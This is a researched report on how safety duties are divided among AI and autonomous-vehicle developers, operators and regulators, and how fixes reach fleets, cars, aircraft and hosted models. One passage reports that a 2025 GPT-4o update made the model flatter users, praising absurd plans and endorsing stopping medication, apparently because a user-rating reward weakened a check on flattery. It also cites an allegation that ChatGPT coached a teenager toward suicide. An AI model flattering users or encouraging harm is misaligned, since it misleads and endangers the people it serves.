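A second paper adds a regulator and a measure of safety. In its simplest version, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, have the regulator move first by announcing a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The firms then agree on a split, the generalist builds the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. Their profits are:

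Generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the firms' costs. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its improvement, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last.

The table uses r = c₀ = c₁ = 1 and a fixed, equal split to keep the arithmetic simple. The 0.49 floor and the two floors in the last row come from the paper's examples.

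| Rule | Safety after the generalist's work | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

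A floor of 0.49 on the specialist makes the product less safe, even though the product was already slightly safer than that without the rule. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens and will still make a tiny profit by doing so, so the generalist stops working on safety. The specialist then does all the work and stops at the legal minimum. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and the lowest would cut it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both firms a share, some weak floor on the specialist reduces safety.

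A floor of 1 on the specialist alone raises safety, but the generalist does only enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing and takes all the profit. Floors on both firms achieve the same safety and leave both better off than they would be without regulation. The firms could not reach that result by promising each other to do more, because once the generalist had paid to reach 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1. Regulation makes the promise binding, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for it.

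The firms in the earlier example failed to buy two $600,000 precautions for the same reason, but neither could see what the other was doing. In this model, the specialist sees exactly how safe the generalist's work is, and the firms still do too little. Better monitoring would not solve the problem unless it also let the firms enforce an agreement.

The backfiring result assumes that safer products earn more. If customers can't tell a safe chatbot from a dangerous one, the simple model predicts no voluntary safety work for a weak floor to displace. The risk of backfiring is therefore greater for hospital software, which buyers may test before paying, than for a pharmacy's customer-service assistant. The result also assumes that the specialist can do some of the generalist's work. If it could do none, the generalist would have to meet the floor itself, and a weak floor would not lower safety.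 The model also omits liability for harm, which would give the generalist another reason to keep working on safety.

### Two regulated roles in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for duties on both the developer and the operator. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. This will usually be the vehicle's maker or the developer of its software. If the vehicle can travel without anyone on board ready to take control, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must also oversee the journey, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Both must be of good repute and good financial standing.

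One company may be both developer and operator. An operator may also contract out maintenance or even its remote staff, but it keeps ultimate legal responsibility, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). A British equivalent of Avomo could therefore inspect the cars, but the regulator would still hold the licensed operator responsible. A fleet's operator would probably handle everything except the driving, including insurance. The owner of a private car might remain responsible for insuring and maintaining it, while a licensed operator dealt with breakdowns. A British Cybercab buyer could therefore share responsibility with two companies, the developer and the operator.

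Remote staff make this division less clear. The department expects them to identify objects or suggest a path, while the driving system keeps final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If an operator's employee wrongly reports that a lane is clear and the car hits something, the developer could be responsible for a system that accepted bad advice, even though the operator chose and trained the person who gave it.

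Under the Act, a company that gives the government false safety information, or withholds information it must provide, commits a crime unless it took all reasonable precautions. Individuals can face up to five years in prison, or 14 if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. This would cover conduct like that of Boeing's technical pilots. These duties alone would not have informed Lion Air, because companies owe them to the government. Ministers can also require companies to share information with private businesses, which could matter more to an operator trying to understand its developer's software.

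Most of this is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. Under the draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), vehicles would have to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted the principles to cover suppliers and other third parties too, but the draft concentrates on the vehicle. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In late July much of the wider framework still depended on secondary legislation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles* gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

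Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. The service did not use the separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services, which had opened on 15 May. According to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, the driver is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives. A Tesla owner using the supervised software is in much the same legal position.

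When the London Assembly Transport Committee published *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), nobody in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. The national government grants these permits, but Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, must consent. The committee reported that TfL had given no date for its guidance on when it would consent. The committee wants the power to grant permits transferred to TfL.

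### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, but it defines these terms differently than the AI industry does. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The pharmacy is therefore both the provider and the deployer of its assistant, and the developer is the provider of the general-purpose model the assistant runs on.

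The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, test it, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also write instructions that explain the system's accuracy and limits. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system and warn the provider of risks.

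A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A recruitment firm that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would take on the provider's duties for the last reason. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated, for example in its terms, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the recruitment firm could have the same duties with much less help in meeting them.

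Developers of general-purpose models must also give firms that build on those models documentation of their capabilities and limits, although many open-source models are exempt. This helps the pharmacy, but its assistant is probably not high-risk, because the pharmacy intended it for customer service. If the pharmacy had offered it as a source of dosing advice, the assistant might have counted as medical device software and become high-risk. The Act therefore gives companies a reason to describe a product's purpose narrowly, even when they can guess what customers will ask.

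The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, changed the timetable when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The EU postponed these rules partly so that companies would have technical standards to follow, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendment kept 2 August 2026 as the general start date for the Act and for the full enforcement role of the EU's AI Office, as ComplexDiscovery reported. New prohibitions followed on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. On the same day, transparency duties began for systems that generate text, images, audio or video and were on the market before August.

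Until December 2027, the Act therefore places more duties on the developer of a general-purpose model than on a firm that adapts it for hiring or lending. In Laufer and colleagues' terms, this is closest to regulating the generalist alone, which raised safety in the example to 0.75 instead of 1. The comparison is loose, because the developer's duties mostly concern documentation, and only the developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Once the high-risk rules apply, the division of safety work will depend largely on how demanding the technical standards are. If they require less of a hiring tool than careful employers already expect, the model's developer could leave more of that work to the firm that adapts it.

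## Who controls updates, recalls and withdrawal

Once someone has developed a correction for a fault, it still has to reach every affected machine. A carmaker may have to persuade millions of owners to accept it. A robotaxi company that owns its cars can install it in days without asking anyone, and the developer of a hosted AI model can do the same.

### Recalls of privately owned cars

An American carmaker that learns of a safety defect must tell NHTSA and the cars' owners, and must repair the cars for free unless they are more than 15 years old. No federal law requires owners to bring their cars in. NHTSA aims for a 100% repair rate for every recall, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. But NHTSA reported that only 60% of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled between 2014 and 2018 had been repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall.

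More recent figures come from Recall Masters, a company that sells recall services to carmakers and dealers. *Recalls Hit 28 Million Vehicles In 2025* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that by February 2026 dealers had repaired about 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025. Some of those recalls were only weeks old, so the share will rise, but probably not close to 100%. *Recalls Were Up in 2025, but So Were Completed Repairs* (Digital Dealer, 2026) reports that completion eventually stalls between 75% and 87%.

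Owners of older cars respond least to recalls. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, puts the average recall completion rate at 83% for newer vehicles and 44% for those 5 to 10 years old. The published figures for cars over 10 years old conflict, but all of them imply that most recalled cars of that age stay unrepaired. Coverager's *The challenges of increasing vehicle recall completions* puts the rate at 15%. The Alliance says the rate drops "by 15 percent", which would leave it at 29% if the Alliance meant percentage points and 37% if it didn't. Coverager may have misread the same statistic.

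Some owners decide that the repair isn't worth the trouble. In a University of Michigan survey of 516 people about recalls, 38% worried that the dealer would recommend extra work, 37% did not want to give up the car and 36% expected a long wait, according to Safety+Health's *Survey asks consumers*. F&I and Showroom reported that inconvenience also came first in a 2023 survey of people with cars at least five years old.

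Other owners never hear about the recall. In 2018 an Arizona man died when a recalled airbag malfunctioned in a 2002 Honda Civic he had bought three months earlier. According to Coverager, Honda said it had mailed 12 notices and tried to call 20 times over four years, but it did not know the car had changed hands. Federal law does not require dealers to repair a recalled used car before they sell it, or even to mention the recall.

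Rental firms have a stricter duty. In 2004 two sisters, Raechel and Jacqueline Houck, died in a rented Chrysler PT Cruiser that caught fire and hit a truck. Chrysler had recalled the model for a leaking steering hose, but the rental company had not had the car repaired. Since June 2016 a federal law named after the sisters has barred rental firms with 35 or more vehicles from renting out a car with an open recall. A firm must generally take the car out of service within 24 hours of receiving the notice, or 48 hours if the recall covers more than 5,000 of its vehicles. If no repair is available yet, the firm may rent out the car only after taking any interim precautions the manufacturer has specified. The law does not cover someone who rents out three cars through an app, although the customer knows just as little about the car's history.

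Over-the-air updates remove the trip to the dealer. Manufacturers issued 24 software recalls between January and 10 March 2026 and could correct half of them remotely. That half accounted for 85% of the 6.4 million vehicles affected, according to AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics* (2026). But updates cannot replace a faulty part such as an airbag, and an old car may have no connection to receive them.

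Sending a remedy remotely also does not guarantee that it works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, one of the complaints in *Benavides*. It sent the correction over the air. Four months later NHTSA opened a query into whether the correction was adequate, partly because updated cars were still crashing. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

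### Waymo's school-bus recall

A robotaxi company has no reluctant owners to persuade, so Waymo's recalls are a cleaner test of whether installing a correction in every car solves the problem.

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released driving software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led a car that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, when children may be crossing.

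Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone.

The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). In Austin, the school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travelled to and from school. On 24 November an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would agree and whether it had developed a software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally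 and decided on a recall anyway. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December and had no other owners to notify, because it owned every car.

This recall was therefore 100% complete on the day it began, a rate that carmakers don't reach after years of sending letters to owners. But on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

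Bot Mutiny stresses that a query is not a finding, and the word "most" is weaker evidence than it sounds because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year has passed since the update. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next ten months of school, most would have come after the update, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates. Waymo's figure is not conclusive either, since a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation.

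Even on the favourable reading, the correction did not stop the behaviour. It may have addressed only the cause Waymo had identified. A car that drives on to avoid blocking a bus needs a different correction from one that fails to detect the stop arm. NHTSA is now investigating what caused the later incidents.

Completion rates can mislead when used to compare fleets with private cars. If owners bring in 75% of the cars in a recall and the new part always works, the recall removes 75% of the danger. An update that reaches every car in a fleet but prevents only half of the incidents removes 50%.

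### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

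Phil Koopman, who had criticised Mercedes's promise to accept responsibility for its cars, wrote that Waymo responded to problems with school buses, flooded roads and construction zones by making a quick fix and continuing to operate, and that more incidents followed each time. His *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* also argues that temporary limits on where a car may drive are hard to get right, because a company cannot track every hazard in real time. He notes that the recalls came only after prominent news stories, but concedes that this does not prove the stories caused them.

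This list is somewhat skewed toward failures, because a quick fix that works produces no further incidents and probably no headlines. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether three of Waymo's four quick fixes failed or three of forty. Koopman is more pessimistic about this gap and asks how many other quick fixes the public has never heard of. Waymo has the figures and could settle the question by publishing them.

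Events in the autumn supported him. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. A few days later, three of the cars drove into lanes marked as closed with cones, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

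Whether the update failed depends on the timing. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates an incursion by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, before the update. Rivers dates the three-car incident in the recall documents to 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the Burlingame incursion in the previous week, which fits the later date. If these are the same event, the update had been out for three days when it failed.

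On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had kept entering construction zones despite the corrective measures taken after May, and because one had apparently tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, which took its driverless service off freeways in every market.

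On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One covered closed freeway lanes, and its remedy was still in development. The other covered intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the update for the second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

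| Recall | Vehicles | Correction | Further incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update on every car by 17 November 2025 | Most of those NHTSA identified |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Tighter weather limits and new maps by 20 April, as an interim measure | Yes, according to Koopman, after the first quick fix |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update on every driverless car by 29 June | Similar incidents from October |
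| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Update on 6 November, then withdrawal from freeways; final remedy pending | Three cars on 9 November, before the withdrawal |
| Traffic directed by hand, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update completed on 6 November | None reported by late November |

The June recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving. The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet. One report also gave 3,871 for November, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, probably because someone carried over the June number.

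The withdrawal is the most dependable correction in the table, because a car that never enters a freeway cannot enter a closed lane on one, whether or not its software recognises cones. It also avoids Koopman's objection to temporary limits, because Waymo has to know only where the freeways are, not where crews are working on a given night. However, it makes passengers' trips slower, and some of those trips may move to human drivers.

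No maker of ordinary cars could have done the same. A manufacturer can advise owners not to drive a car with a very dangerous defect until it is repaired, but some will drive it anyway. Tesla would have control more like Waymo's over a privately owned Cybercab, because the purchase agreement lets Tesla change where the car may go. If Tesla excluded the places an owner bought the car to reach, the owner would still have to keep making payments on it.

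### Airworthiness directives and the Airbus A320

Aviation gets corrections installed quickly without any remote control over the aircraft. It does so by making it illegal to fly without them.

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft soon recovered, but it diverted to Tampa, and at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus traced the problem to the ELAC, a flight-control computer that moves the elevators and ailerons. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in ELACs running a recent version of the software.

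On 28 November Airbus told airlines to act, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency airworthiness directive the same day. About 6,000 A320-family aircraft, more than half of those in service, needed a correction to the computer. From the end of 29 November, none of them could carry passengers until its operator had made the correction. The directive allowed up to three flights without passengers so that an airline could get an aircraft to a maintenance base. The FAA issued its own directive for American aircraft.

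The airlines did the work, sending technicians to each aircraft. For most aircraft, a technician connected a device in the cockpit and reinstalled the previous version of the software, which took two or three hours. Some older aircraft needed a different computer. Many airlines finished overnight, but Jetstar cancelled about 90 flights, and Avianca, with some 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for travel over the next ten days. By 1 December Airbus counted fewer than 100 aircraft still to be modified, which means the airlines had fixed more than 98% of the affected aircraft in three days.

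Most directives are slower. The authority usually publishes a proposal, takes comments and then sets a deadline in months, flight hours or number of flights, depending on the danger. Operators can propose another way to reach the same level of safety. But once a deadline passes, each flight without the correction is a separate violation of American rules. Unlike a car recall, which binds only the manufacturer, the directive binds whoever operates the aircraft.

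Private owners have the same duty but less help. The owner of a 40-year-old Cessna has to find out about the directive, hire a mechanic and often pay for the work. A mechanic checks compliance at the annual inspection, so an owner who missed a directive in March could fly illegally and unnoticed until the next one. In the A320 case, the airlines acted quickly because they had maintenance departments as well as a legal duty.

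It also helped that Airbus was reverting to earlier software. That software had flown for years without this fault, so EASA could act before the investigation was finished, when it described the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor in the JetBlue incident. Waymo's school-bus update was new code, and nobody could know how it would behave around thousands of buses until cars running it encountered them. Waymo could in principle have returned to the software it used before August 2025, but it would have lost any other improvements in the newer version.

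### Updates and retirement of hosted models

OpenAI, like Airbus, responded to a faulty update by restoring the earlier version. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in a way that made the model flatter its users. People posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI first adjusted the model's standing instructions, then on 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. None of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users had to do anything to get the restored version.

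In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the model anyway because its other evaluations and a trial with users had given favourable results.

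Restoring an old version of a model undoes only the changes made in the new one. Adam Raine, whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later reversed. The reversal therefore could not have corrected any behaviour of GPT-4o that contributed to his death.

Businesses that build on hosted models can often avoid sudden changes by choosing a fixed version. A developer may offer both a general name, which always points to its latest release, and a dated version that stays the same. Behaviour can differ greatly between versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. That change would have broken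 a product that relied on the old behaviour, though it does not show that the model had become worse in general.

Suppose the pharmacy with the customer-service assistant tests one dated version on 500 questions about medicines. Its test results stay valid as long as it keeps that version. But if the developer later finds that the version gives dangerous advice about epilepsy drugs and corrects the next one, customers keep getting that advice until someone at the pharmacy switches. The pharmacy is then like the car owner who has not acted on a recall notice, except that the people at risk are its customers. Developers can reduce the danger by changing the filters around an unchanged model, but then the pharmacy is no longer using quite the product it tested.

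Developers also retire fixed versions. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to that model fail after the retirement date. Retirement works like a recall with a deadline, and it affects every deployer, including those who ignored the notice. It also makes the pharmacy repeat its tests on the developer's schedule, even if its old version was working well.

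A government can force a withdrawal with much less warning. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concluded that the government was in practice licensing models.

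For those 19 days, a deployer that depended on either model had to switch to another or stop, even if it had chosen a fixed version. The episode shows that a government can take a hosted model away from all its users almost at once, which could be useful if a model turned out to be dangerous. It also shows that this power has few procedural limits. NHTSA has to find a defect and let the carmaker respond before it can order a recall. Export controls serve national security and contain no comparable test of whether a model is defective.

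### Models nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model has no list of who holds the old version when it publishes a better one. Honda was writing to the wrong owner in Arizona, but it at least knew that the car existed and had an address to write to.

Withdrawing a model achieves little once other people have copied it, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in 2022. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found images of child sexual abuse in the dataset used to train the model. It recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but anyone who wanted the model could still get it from people who had copied the files.

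Withdrawing a dangerous version of an open-weight model can still reduce its use. Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company, which can remove its own copy, and casual users may take whatever version is easiest to find. But the people who want the dangerous version are the least likely to give it up. This problem rarely arises in car recalls, because hardly anyone wants to keep a faulty airbag.

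The same permanence protects honest users. Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal would not have affected a hospital running an open-weight model on its own servers. A researcher can repeat an experiment on the same model files years later, when a hosted model from the same period may no longer exist. Someone using a model for private, low-risk work can reasonably prefer one that no company or government can alter.

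### When users should be able to refuse

The weight this preference deserves depends on who gets hurt. A Waymo that enters a construction zone endangers the crew, who never agreed to the risk, so it would make no sense to let each passenger choose the older software. A private driver with defective brakes also endangers people who never agreed to the risk. American law lets that driver ignore a recall largely because enforcing repairs against millions of motorists would be expensive and unpopular, which is a poor reason from a pedestrian's point of view.

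The choice is harder with a chatbot, where the user is often the one at risk. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, including some who regarded the old model as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT permanently in February 2026. Users who had organised their work around GPT-4o had a fair complaint. But some of the people who most urgently wanted it back may have had the kind of dependence on it that the plaintiffs suing OpenAI describe as a defect.

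If everyone could refuse every update, hosted models would have the same completion rates as private car recalls. Deployers can't rely on their own tests if the developer can change anything at any time, and a bad update then reaches everyone as fast as a good one. A workable compromise would be for the developer to keep the old version available for a fixed period after an ordinary update, and to withdraw it immediately only when it is dangerous. The developer would still decide what counts as dangerous, so it should have to publish its reasons. EASA published its reasons for the A320 on the day it acted, so any airline could read which computer was at fault, which aircraft had it and which flights were still allowed.

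## Faults shared by a whole fleet

An update sent to a whole fleet can put the same fault in every machine. Even without an update, machines with identical software tend to fail in the same circumstances. A company can therefore make failures rarer on average and still have many more of them on its worst day.

### The same average with a worse worst day

The variance of the number of failures in a day measures how widely that number swings around its average. For a fleet, the variance is

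Np(1−p)[1+(N−1)ρ]

Here N is the number of vehicles, p is the probability that a given vehicle fails on a given day, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles. If ρ is 0, one vehicle's failure gives no information about whether another will fail, and if ρ is 1, either all the vehicles fail or none do.

A fleet of 4,000 vehicles, slightly smaller than Waymo's, with p = 0.001 has an average of Np, or 4 failures a day, whatever the correlation. If the failures are independent, the variance is just under 4 and the standard deviation is about 2. If ρ is 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, or about 401. The variance is then about 1,600 and the standard deviation about 40.

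If failures were independent, 13 or more cars would fail on the same day about once in ten years. With a correlation of 0.1, the whole fleet might stop once every 10,000 days, or 27 years, with an average of 3.6 failures on the other days. Or 400 cars might stop every hundredth day and none in between. Both patterns average 4 failures a day with a standard deviation of about 40, so the formula shows that there will be bad days but not how bad they will be. Under the first pattern, a company could operate for a decade with an excellent record and not know that its whole fleet could stop at once.

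This matters only if 4,000 failures at once do more harm than 4,000 spread over about three years. They clearly do when cars stall, because a tow truck can remove one car, but several hundred can block tow trucks and ambulances. The difference is less clear for bad advice from a chatbot, because a wrong dosing schedule hurts each patient about as much whether or not others receive one that day, and a sudden cluster of injuries may even expose the fault sooner.

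Icy roads and other shared conditions also cause many human drivers to fail at once. Identical software adds three more causes of simultaneous failure: a shared design flaw, a shared update and dependence on the same outside service.

### A flaw in every copy

A design flaw often causes errors in only a few machines at a time. Every Waymo had the software flaw that led cars into closed freeway lanes, but only the cars that came to such a lane could make the mistake. The danger is greater when many machines meet the triggering condition at once.

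A flaw in a Windows fix caused an outage of Microsoft's email service on 12 November 2026. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft had begun installing the fix in July on its gateway servers, which connect customers to their email. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the flaw: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and without the flaw it would have caused no disruption.

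As servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to the ones that still worked, and those froze as well. More than 80% stopped responding in under two hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), and the barriers meant to confine a failure to one region did not hold. The servers shared a flaw, and each failure also made the next more likely, whereas a car that breaks down does not usually make other cars more likely to break down.

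### One update, everywhere at once

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a data file describing new kinds of attack. The file made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st input where there were only 20, which crashed Windows. The crashes affected about 8.5 million devices and disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and shops, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026). CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

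A hosted AI model can go wrong less visibly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025 without taking them offline. One, which began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so the fault affected some users much more than others.

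The other two faults came from changes Anthropic made in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other involved a bug in the software that prepares the models to run on Google's chips. Anthropic had unknowingly suppressed this bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a different problem, and removing the workaround exposed it.

The pharmacy with the customer-service assistant would notice an outage immediately and could send customers to a pharmacist. It would probably not notice if one answer in a hundred became slightly worse. Whether a change affected the pharmacy at all would also depend on which part of the developer's service had changed. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes in spring 2026 degraded Claude Code and two related products but did not affect the interface that other companies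 build on.

### Dependence on an outside service

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to the company's remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited too long for an answer. Some of the waiting cars then blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, clearing such a jam could mean moving particular cars first, which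 is difficult if remote staff deal with each car as a separate problem. Waymo eventually had the fleet pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported.

It makes sense for a single car to ask for help at a junction where the traffic lights are out. But the power cut made many cars ask at once, and Waymo had too few staff to handle the requests, which caused a traffic jam.

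A worse stoppage followed in China on 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a subsidiary of the internet company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, including on elevated roads. 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports several rear-end collisions and attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with the company's cloud servers, which made each car stop where it was. This explanation is plausible, but Apollo Go had still not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

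These causes depend on who controls the software and servers, and hardly on who owns the machines. If 4,000 families owned Cybercabs, the cars would share flaws and updates just as cars in a taxi fleet do. Copies of an open-weight model that people run at home share its design flaws, but they aren't affected by its developer's bad updates or outages.

### Catching a bad update

In a staged release, the company sends an update to a small group of machines first and watches what happens. This would very probably have caught CrowdStrike's faulty file, which crashed machines almost immediately. CrowdStrike was already releasing its main program in stages, but it sent data files like this one to everyone at once because customers want protection from a new attack as soon as possible. It has since begun staging these files too, so some customers wait longer for protection.

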